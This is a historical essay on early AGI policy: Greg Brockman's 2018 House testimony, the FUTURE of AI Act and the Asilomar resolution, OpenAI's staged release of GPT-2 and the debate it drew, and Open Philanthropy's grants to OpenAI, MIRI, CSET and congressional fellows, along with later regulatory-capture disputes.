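Brockman returned to Congress on 26 June 2018, two months after OpenAI published its Charter, and this time he talked about AGI at length. Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee had called the hearing partly to understand "the difference between narrow and general" AI, according to the committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018). VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) described it beforehand as a hearing on AGI.

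The transcript of the House Science Committee hearing *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows that the term "AGI" had reached Congress without changing its priorities much. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican and subcommittee chair, defined AGI correctly in her opening statement, said it was "decades away", and quoted Musk's warning that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation. She called the idea of losing control of machines "farfetched", though worth analysing, and said her constituents cared about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. By the end of her statement she was using "AGI" to mean AI in general, and praised its potential to help with "all of the issues we're dealing with today".

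Brockman told the subcommittees that AGI "might actually be in reach sooner than commonly expected". He cited OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He expected this growth to continue for another five years with existing kinds of hardware. If a phone battery that lasted a day had improved as much, he said, it would now last 800 years, and in five more years it would last 100 million years. He said he did not know whether that much computation would be enough for AGI, but that "we can't confidently rule it out".

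Brockman's forecast was wrong, although his arithmetic was correct. Doubling at that pace for five years would have multiplied the computation used in the largest training runs by well over 100,000, but the largest runs of mid-2023 used only about a hundred times as much as those of 2018. He was more accurate about what more computation would do. He mentioned in passing a neural network that had "learned by reading 7,000 books". Nobody asked him about it, but it was the first of OpenAI's GPT models.

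What he told Congress was also consistent with what he had told Musk privately in January, that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. He warned that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, that malicious people might take control of them, and that the economy might grow for its own sake without improving anyone's life.

Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, asked Brockman why he disagreed with Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Persons had just testified that general AI was unlikely "for decades if at all". Brockman answered that people had relied too much on intuition, and that rapid growth in hardware put everyone "in a fog" for the next five years. Persons replied that many experts were "mildly skeptical", because human intelligence was hard to imitate and nobody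 had defined it properly.

Both men had a point, but Brockman could measure one ingredient of progress without knowing how much of it AGI would require. Persons's argument about definitions was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI had defined AGI by the work a machine could do. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked what the "most economically valuable work" in that definition meant. Brockman gave the examples of starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites, two very different jobs that few existing systems could have attempted.

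Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone should worry about the doomsday scenarios. Brockman compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, but said the changes might come much faster. Persons warned against a "science-fiction-type narrative". Fei-Fei Li, the third witness, was a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded a charity that teaches AI to under-represented students. She later said her own doomsday scenario would be waking up in twenty years to find that the people building AI still lacked diversity.

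Of the twelve members who asked questions, only Lipinski, Weber and Veasey pressed the witnesses on AGI or the worst case. Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said the issue for her was "more about that general AI", but then asked about diversity and ethics. The others mostly asked about jobs, education, cybersecurity, foreign competitors and research in their own districts. Lamar Smith, the chairman of the full committee, compared American spending with a reported $7 billion Chinese investment in AI. Weber asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in "a really bad spot", and all three witnesses said yes.

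Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was the most receptive to Brockman's argument. He had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s. He said the algorithms had changed surprisingly little since then, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He thought AI was arriving faster than many politicians understood and wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that Congress had stopped funding in the 1990s.

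Brockman asked for very little. He mainly recommended that the government measure progress in AI, much as he had proposed in 2016. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI needed its own agency, Brockman said that existing ones were well placed to do the job. Musk had told America's state governors a year earlier that AI needed regulation before something went wrong, and Altman had once planned his letter. MIRI, which had no products to protect, had also advised against broad regulation in 2016, so Brockman's answer was not necessarily a company's attempt to avoid a regulator.

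Brockman's public and private statements differed most strikingly on ownership. He told the House that the benefits of AGI belonged "to everyone" and that people like him should not decide the ethical questions alone. Months earlier, if the accounts of the countries plan are right, he had wanted governments to bid for AGI. He also introduced OpenAI as a non-profit without mentioning that it was planning a commercial arm, which Microsoft already knew. He was more frank about secrecy than in 2016, saying that developers needed to start discussing which discoveries were too powerful to share.

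Jack Clark represented OpenAI at another House Science Committee hearing exactly a year later, alongside Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications* lists the main topics as bias, changes in work, and the economy.

### A definition, a resolution and a commission

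In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell, Representative John Delaney and colleagues from both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which defined AGI as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" at least as advanced as a person across the "range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". They took the first part of the definition almost word for word from the 2016 White House report, which had required only the full range of cognitive tasks. The bill's standard was harder to meet because a machine would also have to match a person's emotional and social behavior.

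The bill's definition of AGI had little practical purpose. The bill would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Department on competitiveness, changes in the workforce, bias and privacy, none of which depended on AGI. It never became law. Congress reused much of its definition of ordinary AI in the defence authorisation act of August 2018, but left out the definition of AGI.

That same August, California's legislature went further, though only symbolically, by adopting a resolution that supported the 23 Asilomar AI Principles as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy". Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state Assembly, introduced the resolution. The Future of Life Institute had drawn up the principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the signatories included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking.

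Most of the principles concern matters such as privacy, transparency and autonomous weapons, but the last five deal with what the institute called longer-term issues. One requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself. Another says that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization", which directly conflicts with the countries plan that OpenAI's leaders discussed later that year.

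The influence is easy to trace because the legislators endorsed a document written by people who worried about superintelligence. But the resolution created no duty, office or budget, and it did not require any company to change its work. Lawmakers could support it without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

The defence act of 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and gave it staff and money. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its fifteen members included Horvitz, Moore and Chien, three of the four witnesses from the 2016 Senate hearing. The fourth witness, Brockman, was not a member, nor was anyone else from OpenAI. People who took AGI seriously may have been able to reach the commission through Jason Matheny, who had helped lead the 2016 research plan and by then had founded a think tank with Open Philanthropy's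 money.

The commissioners published their final report in March 2021. Its two parts are titled "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition", and none of its sixteen chapters is about AGI. The commissioners warned that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Like Altman in 2017, they used competition with China to argue for billions of dollars of public money, but they could point to China's published plans, companies and armed forces without claiming that anyone had started an AGI Manhattan Project.

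## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, less than eight months after Greg Brockman raised the subject of secrecy in Congress, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI was the first major laboratory known to cite safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. Many AI researchers thought OpenAI's real motive was publicity.

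### What OpenAI published and what it held back

GPT-2 continued whatever text a person gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT model, released in 2018. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a fluent news story featuring an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires under water. Even on familiar subjects, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

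OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a research paper, some code and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters, a figure it later corrected to 124 million. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. The announcement did not mention AGI, though it quoted OpenAI's Charter on publishing less. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion.

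OpenAI was concerned about misuse before GPT-2. In early 2018, some of its staff co-wrote a report on the malicious use of AI that discussed whether researchers should delay publishing some findings. That August, Jack Clark argued in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he used it to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the quality startled him.

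Cameron gave two other motives. Withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", a way to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing everything. Cameron also thought that other companies were about to start discussing the subject and that OpenAI should "try and frame this" first. In January, Google researchers had written that a similar model might generate "realistic, long articles". The public announcement included the first of these motives but not the second.

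### The staged release

In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and said it would release larger ones in stages, so that people could study each before the next came out. It also began sharing the unreleased versions with selected research partners. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and the full model in November.

The partners found some grounds for concern. In a Cornell University study described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. But a person had selected the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. OpenAI's own detector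 caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, well short of the 99.9 per cent or more that OpenAI thought a working system would probably need.

The Cornell researchers also had people rate the text's credibility out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million version 6.72, a small enough difference to make OpenAI more willing to release the larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it admitted that it could not see every threat. For most of the nine months the public had only the weaker versions, so the finding is better evidence about those than about the full model.

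### What the researchers objected to

Much of the first reaction was mockery. Yann LeCun pointed out on Twitter that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, quoted by The Next Web, wrote that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown up the story. He complained that OpenAI had given journalists early access to its results, under an agreement to publish on the same day, but that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

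Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, led the more earnest criticism, according to an essay carried by Zeus News. The Next Web paraphrased her as saying that she worried more about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI. Many headlines said that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, which went well beyond OpenAI's stated uncertainty. OpenAI's representatives replied that they were worried about text generators in general and had not known whether this one was dangerous. But they had announced a new model and warned about such models in the same email to journalists, and could have predicted the headlines.

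Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the best case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He divided risky technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. But a deceptive technology, he argued, loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could fool the public by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas nearly everyone has known this since Photoshop. Zhang also argued that other scientists could not check OpenAI's results without the model, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it thought a delay was necessary.

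Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried mainly that someone could cheaply produce thousands of different comments to make an opinion look popular. Even readers who knew this was possible couldn't tell which comments were real. This is a good reply because doubting one striking photograph is much easier than doubting everyone in an online discussion.

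Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models and took the danger seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) compared an unannounced release to publishing a software flaw before anyone has had time to fix it. But he estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000 at most, which a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford but many of the people who might build defences could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

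Howard's point about defenders was the strongest objection to OpenAI's policy. Sharing the model with partners only partly answered it, because OpenAI chose the partners. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that researchers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

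### The reaction in AI policy

People who worked on AI policy were much more favourable. A review of 2019 by CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny had founded, described their reactions as "largely positive". They appreciated the attempt to set norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". They had some ties to OpenAI, since Open Philanthropy had funded both CSET and OpenAI, and several policy scholars had commented on a draft of the announcement.

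One of those scholars was Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, praised OpenAI for starting the conversation but described a "pretext problem", in which a company exaggerates a risk to justify secrecy that suits it for other reasons. She proposed that companies disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI largely did this with GPT-2, which is partly why critics could dispute its decision in such detail.

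### Promotion or practice

The prospect of AGI explains a good deal of the decision, although OpenAI had not mentioned it in its announcement. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. There were none, so OpenAI was creating one. Cameron told Shevlane that if publication norms did not start to change while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered.

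This argument persuaded at least one person whom the direct danger of GPT-2 had not. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and planned to publish it. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still intended to go ahead. Then a researcher at MIRI told him that the harm from "babbling text" was probably small. What mattered, the researcher said, was getting laboratories used to caution before they built far more powerful systems. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to be the famous case of someone who broke a norm that might one day be important. (His copy also turned out to be much worse than the original.)

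The same mission made OpenAI easy to distrust. When a laboratory says it is building the most important technology in history, its warning that a model may be too powerful to publish also sounds like a claim of progress. Shevlane noticed that this problem is hard to avoid, because a laboratory has to say a model can do something new to justify withholding it, and researchers compete for credit for new work. Many researchers thought GPT-2 was only a larger version of existing work, so they took the warning as an attempt to claim a breakthrough.

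OpenAI also stood to gain from attention. Within a month of withholding GPT-2, it had a new company for raising money, and Microsoft invested that July. Nothing in the published emails of Microsoft's executives, however, suggests that OpenAI's warning impressed them. OpenAI could instead have advertised GPT-2's abilities by releasing it, as Google had done with BERT.

The interviews suggest that the staff were sincerely worried about misuse and also wanted to influence how people talked about it. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own people, speaking afterward. But Clark had argued for secrecy six months before GPT-2, and the founders had privately planned since 2016 to share less as AI improved. OpenAI therefore probably did not invent the policy to promote one model. The earlier plans also give some support to critics who suspected that OpenAI used GPT-2 as a convenient occasion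 for a change it already wanted.

### Whether other laboratories followed

The delay could work only if other groups able to build such a model also held back, and several did. The start-up Hugging Face did not release a larger model until OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI overestimated the risk but followed its lead out of respect. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion, and both kept their models private. Cameron attributed Nvidia's decision to fear of bad publicity and Microsoft's to concern about the risks, but Shevlane could not interview the researchers involved.

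Others disagreed with the policy. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to learn how to detect it. They held back the largest version at first but gave it to researchers who asked. Their lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders would have nothing to study. In August two graduates of Brown University published a copy of the full GPT-2, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model.

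Google's commercial interests worked against the delay. Its cloud business gave free computing to Leahy and the Brown graduates. One of the graduates told Shevlane that the business wanted to show how well Google's chips trained large models. The business asked the graduates to publish quietly.

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". A malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model, and companies proved better than universities at restraining their researchers. Staged release did not become a settled norm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommended it, but that when Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the model leaked after 12 days.

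In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through an online service instead of letting people download it. OpenAI could then watch for misuse and cut off offenders. It could also charge for access, so it now had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to restrict the model.

### The objections in hindsight

The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The full model has been freely available since November 2019 and is not known for causing serious harm. Later models write far better, but that is not evidence that GPT-2 could have done much damage.

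The complaint that GPT-2 was only a bigger version of existing models looks weak in hindsight. Howard had answered at the time that showing what is possible is often the most important step. Melanie Mitchell had good evidence for her doubts. *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) reported that GPT-2 solved about 70 per cent of a set of pronoun puzzles, but only 51 per cent, no better than guessing, once researchers removed accidental clues. She said she would bet against more layers and better data alone producing a computer that could converse like the one in *Star Trek*. ChatGPT came close three years later, although OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. The arrival of much stronger systems within a few years supports the argument that GPT-2 was useful practice.

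Zhang hoped that awareness would protect people, with mixed results. Most people now know that a machine may have written what they read, but they often can't tell when one has. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that detection would get harder as models grew, and in July 2023 it withdrew a later detector for being too inaccurate. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) had argued that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security. A software company can fix a published flaw, but there is no similar fix for readers who believe convincing text.

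Zhang also feared that 2019 would begin a shift towards secrecy, and at the leading companies it largely did. Vincent reported in The Verge that when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, many researchers complained about how little the company disclosed. In its technical report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size and training methods. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered, which was the problem Crootof had described in 2019.

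## Effective altruist funders and how they were regarded

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, Holden Karnofsky had been on its board for nearly two years. He ran the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, which had obtained the seat in connection with its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy later spent far more on a Washington think tank and paid for advisers in government offices. Critics of this spending have claimed that the funders had access to powerful people, that the access changed policy, and that the aim was commercial advantage. They often treat these claims as a single accusation, but the evidence for access is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

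### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal, which it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI liked. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

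Open Philanthropy was open about paying for influence with its grant to OpenAI. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It used the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. If such AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best laboratories to be close to. Vicarious might have been a third, but it published too little for an outsider to tell.

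Open Philanthropy also disclosed some personal ties to OpenAI, though disclosing them did not remove the conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would therefore be overseeing the work of his housemates. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI a leading laboratory, and it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it consulted.

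### The case against the grant

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who shared the worry about AGI. Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger who had once lived with Christiano, had heard people call the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. He drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI safety. He had in mind people who would look into AI safety a year later, see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, and take this as an endorsement.

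Hoffman made a more basic objection in another essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. While DeepMind was well ahead, he argued, it had time to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. Once it had a credible competitor, each laboratory would have a reason to hurry in case the other was careless. He thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI that were working on the problem. He granted that many people at OpenAI sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

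Replying to Hoffman in the comments, one reader saw no evidence that OpenAI, with its famous founders and its pick of researchers, needed Open Philanthropy's approval. Another pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion had been pledged but was not yet in the bank. Musk's lawsuit later showed the second reader was right. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half what Musk, the main donor, usually gave, so the price of the seat was substantial. But Hoffman had already replied that, if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to enlarge an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

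Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would have existed anyway, which is true, since it was already fifteen months old when the grant was made. One defender, who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised money and set up its for-profit company sooner. If so, Open Philanthropy may have slowed it down a little. Most critics, however, asked whether the grant made OpenAI faster or stronger, and nobody can measure that. Even some supporters think that the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI sped it up more than the $30 million did.

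It is also hard to judge what the seat achieved. Karnofsky held it from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), a period that included the "countries plan", the GPT-2 decision and the investment from Microsoft. His part in those decisions remains largely unknown. People who think he did some good say confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from giving details. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He said much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

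Later events showed that a board seat guaranteed little. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

### MIRI's smaller grants

Open Philanthropy was more cautious with MIRI, which had been warning about superintelligence for much longer. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It was not convinced that MIRI's approach to safety was better than others, and it had trouble judging the quality of the research. It also feared that a large grant might suggest a stronger endorsement than it intended. This concern gives Hoffman's argument some support, because it shows that Open Philanthropy itself expected people to read a grant's size as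 a measure of approval.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. It had changed its mind mostly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

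OpenAI's grant was sixty times as large as MIRI's first one and eight times as large as the second. MIRI's small size explains part of the difference. The second grant was meant to cover about half of its budget, which implies that MIRI spent about $2.5 million a year and could not easily have used $10 million. Even so, some of MIRI's sympathisers resented the contrast. One of Hoffman's readers described how it felt to have worried about AI "before it was cool", to have somewhat damaged one's reputation by doing so, and then to see the money go to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem three years earlier.

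### A think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy made its largest early grant for AI policy in January 2019, when it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Recipient | Award date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
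| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years |
| Technology policy fellows | January 2022 | $2.87 million |

In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy said it expected governments to make more decisions about AI if progress continued, and wanted them to have good advice. It thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries in technology. Being ahead does not prevent accidents or arms races, which Open Philanthropy considered some of the most important risks from advanced AI. The text does not use the term "AGI".

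The centre's first director was Jason Matheny, who had helped lead the White House's 2016 research plan. Open Philanthropy valued his standing among intelligence officials and his attention to risks from new technology. The rest of the founding team had mostly ordinary national security backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science, working in its open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Toner, who had just been studying Chinese AI in Beijing, was the director of strategy.

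Most of CSET's work was useful to officials who had no opinion about AGI. The centre studied computer chips, China's AI industry and the supply of skilled workers. The Hewlett Foundation's $2 million grant of November 2019, *Georgetown University*, paid for research on how AI would affect cyberattacks and defences, including the risk of accidents. The centre was well established by the time of Good Ventures' grant *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff, had published more than 120 reports, and would receive over $100 million between 2019 and 2025.

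Officials thought well enough of the centre to hire from it. In 2021 Matheny went to the White House to work on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, became the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan, another member of the founding team, later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Open Philanthropy had planned for such moves, listing preparing people for "key roles within the policy community" among the centre's goals. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money led to access is therefore well founded.

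The best candidate for a change in policy is the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Saif Khan had written for CSET about how such controls could work before he moved to the National Security Council, and his research probably affected their design. But the first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and officials justified the new rules by citing China's weapons and surveillance, not AGI. Rivalry with China would probably have led to some policy like this without CSET.

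If CSET did have this effect, it was an odd result of Open Philanthropy's funding. The controls were meant to preserve an American lead, and Open Philanthropy had founded the centre partly because it thought officials were too preoccupied with such leads.

### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also began to pay for individual advisers. It advertised a fellowship that would train people in policy, especially on AI and biotechnology, and help them find six- or twelve-month placements in a government department, a congressional office or a think tank. The 2022 group cost $2.87 million, according to Open Philanthropy. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then began similar work, with Open Philanthropy as its first funder. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* described Horizon's purpose as supplying government with people who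 understood technology, after lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy.

By then effective altruism had lost much of its good reputation. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Fortune noted that FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, the Amodeis' company. The collapse gave journalists good reason to look at where the movement's money went.

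In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, write AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license advanced AI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

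Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. This may well have been true of Horizon's programme, but Open Philanthropy had offered training and help with placements under its own name a year earlier. Lazzaro was unfair to say that Open Philanthropy exercised its influence "covertly", because it had advertised for applicants and published the grants, and a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such staff. Still, a voter who phoned a senator's office would have had no way of knowing who paid its AI adviser.

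The reporting established that the fellows had access to lawmakers but gave little evidence that they changed any law. Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan, and senators had many other reasons to take up AI in the year after ChatGPT. The fellows also competed with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowships.

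There is better evidence of influence after 2022 at the RAND Corporation. Matheny had run this research institute since July 2022, and it also received money from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported Matheny's claim that RAND's work had informed export controls and an executive action on AI. As RAND's head, he had an interest in making this claim, but he had also worked in the White House and would have known whom to ask.

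### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics who thought the aim was commercial usually spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that leading AI companies exaggerated the dangers to get rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting this. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and had much to lose from strict rules. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks.

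Two years later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

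Amodei gave his most detailed answer in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. For example, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

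Sacks replied that a regulator would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval and would handicap the United States against China. That is a reasonable objection to a licensing agency, but it applies to Anthropic's models as much as anyone's, so it does not show that Anthropic wanted to shut out competitors. The exemptions are good evidence against the simplest version of that charge, but weaker evidence against the same charge from a large rival that gives away its models, since rules designed for companies that keep control of their models might suit Anthropic much better.

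The early record also makes a long-standing plan for regulatory capture unlikely. Neither MIRI in 2016 nor Greg Brockman in 2018 asked the government for a regulator. When Open Philanthropy founded CSET, one of its main worries was that the centre might attract "premature regulatory attention" to AI. It would hardly have listed this as a risk of its own grant if it had hoped to profit from regulation.

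Dustin Moskovitz, who was Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which gave them a financial interest in its success. This does not show that they warned about AI for financial reasons, because both had funded work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

### Effective altruism as a political target

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used the term "effective altruism" as an accusation against Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts. He wanted the company to let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). In a post reproduced in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), Hegseth accused the company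 of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission.

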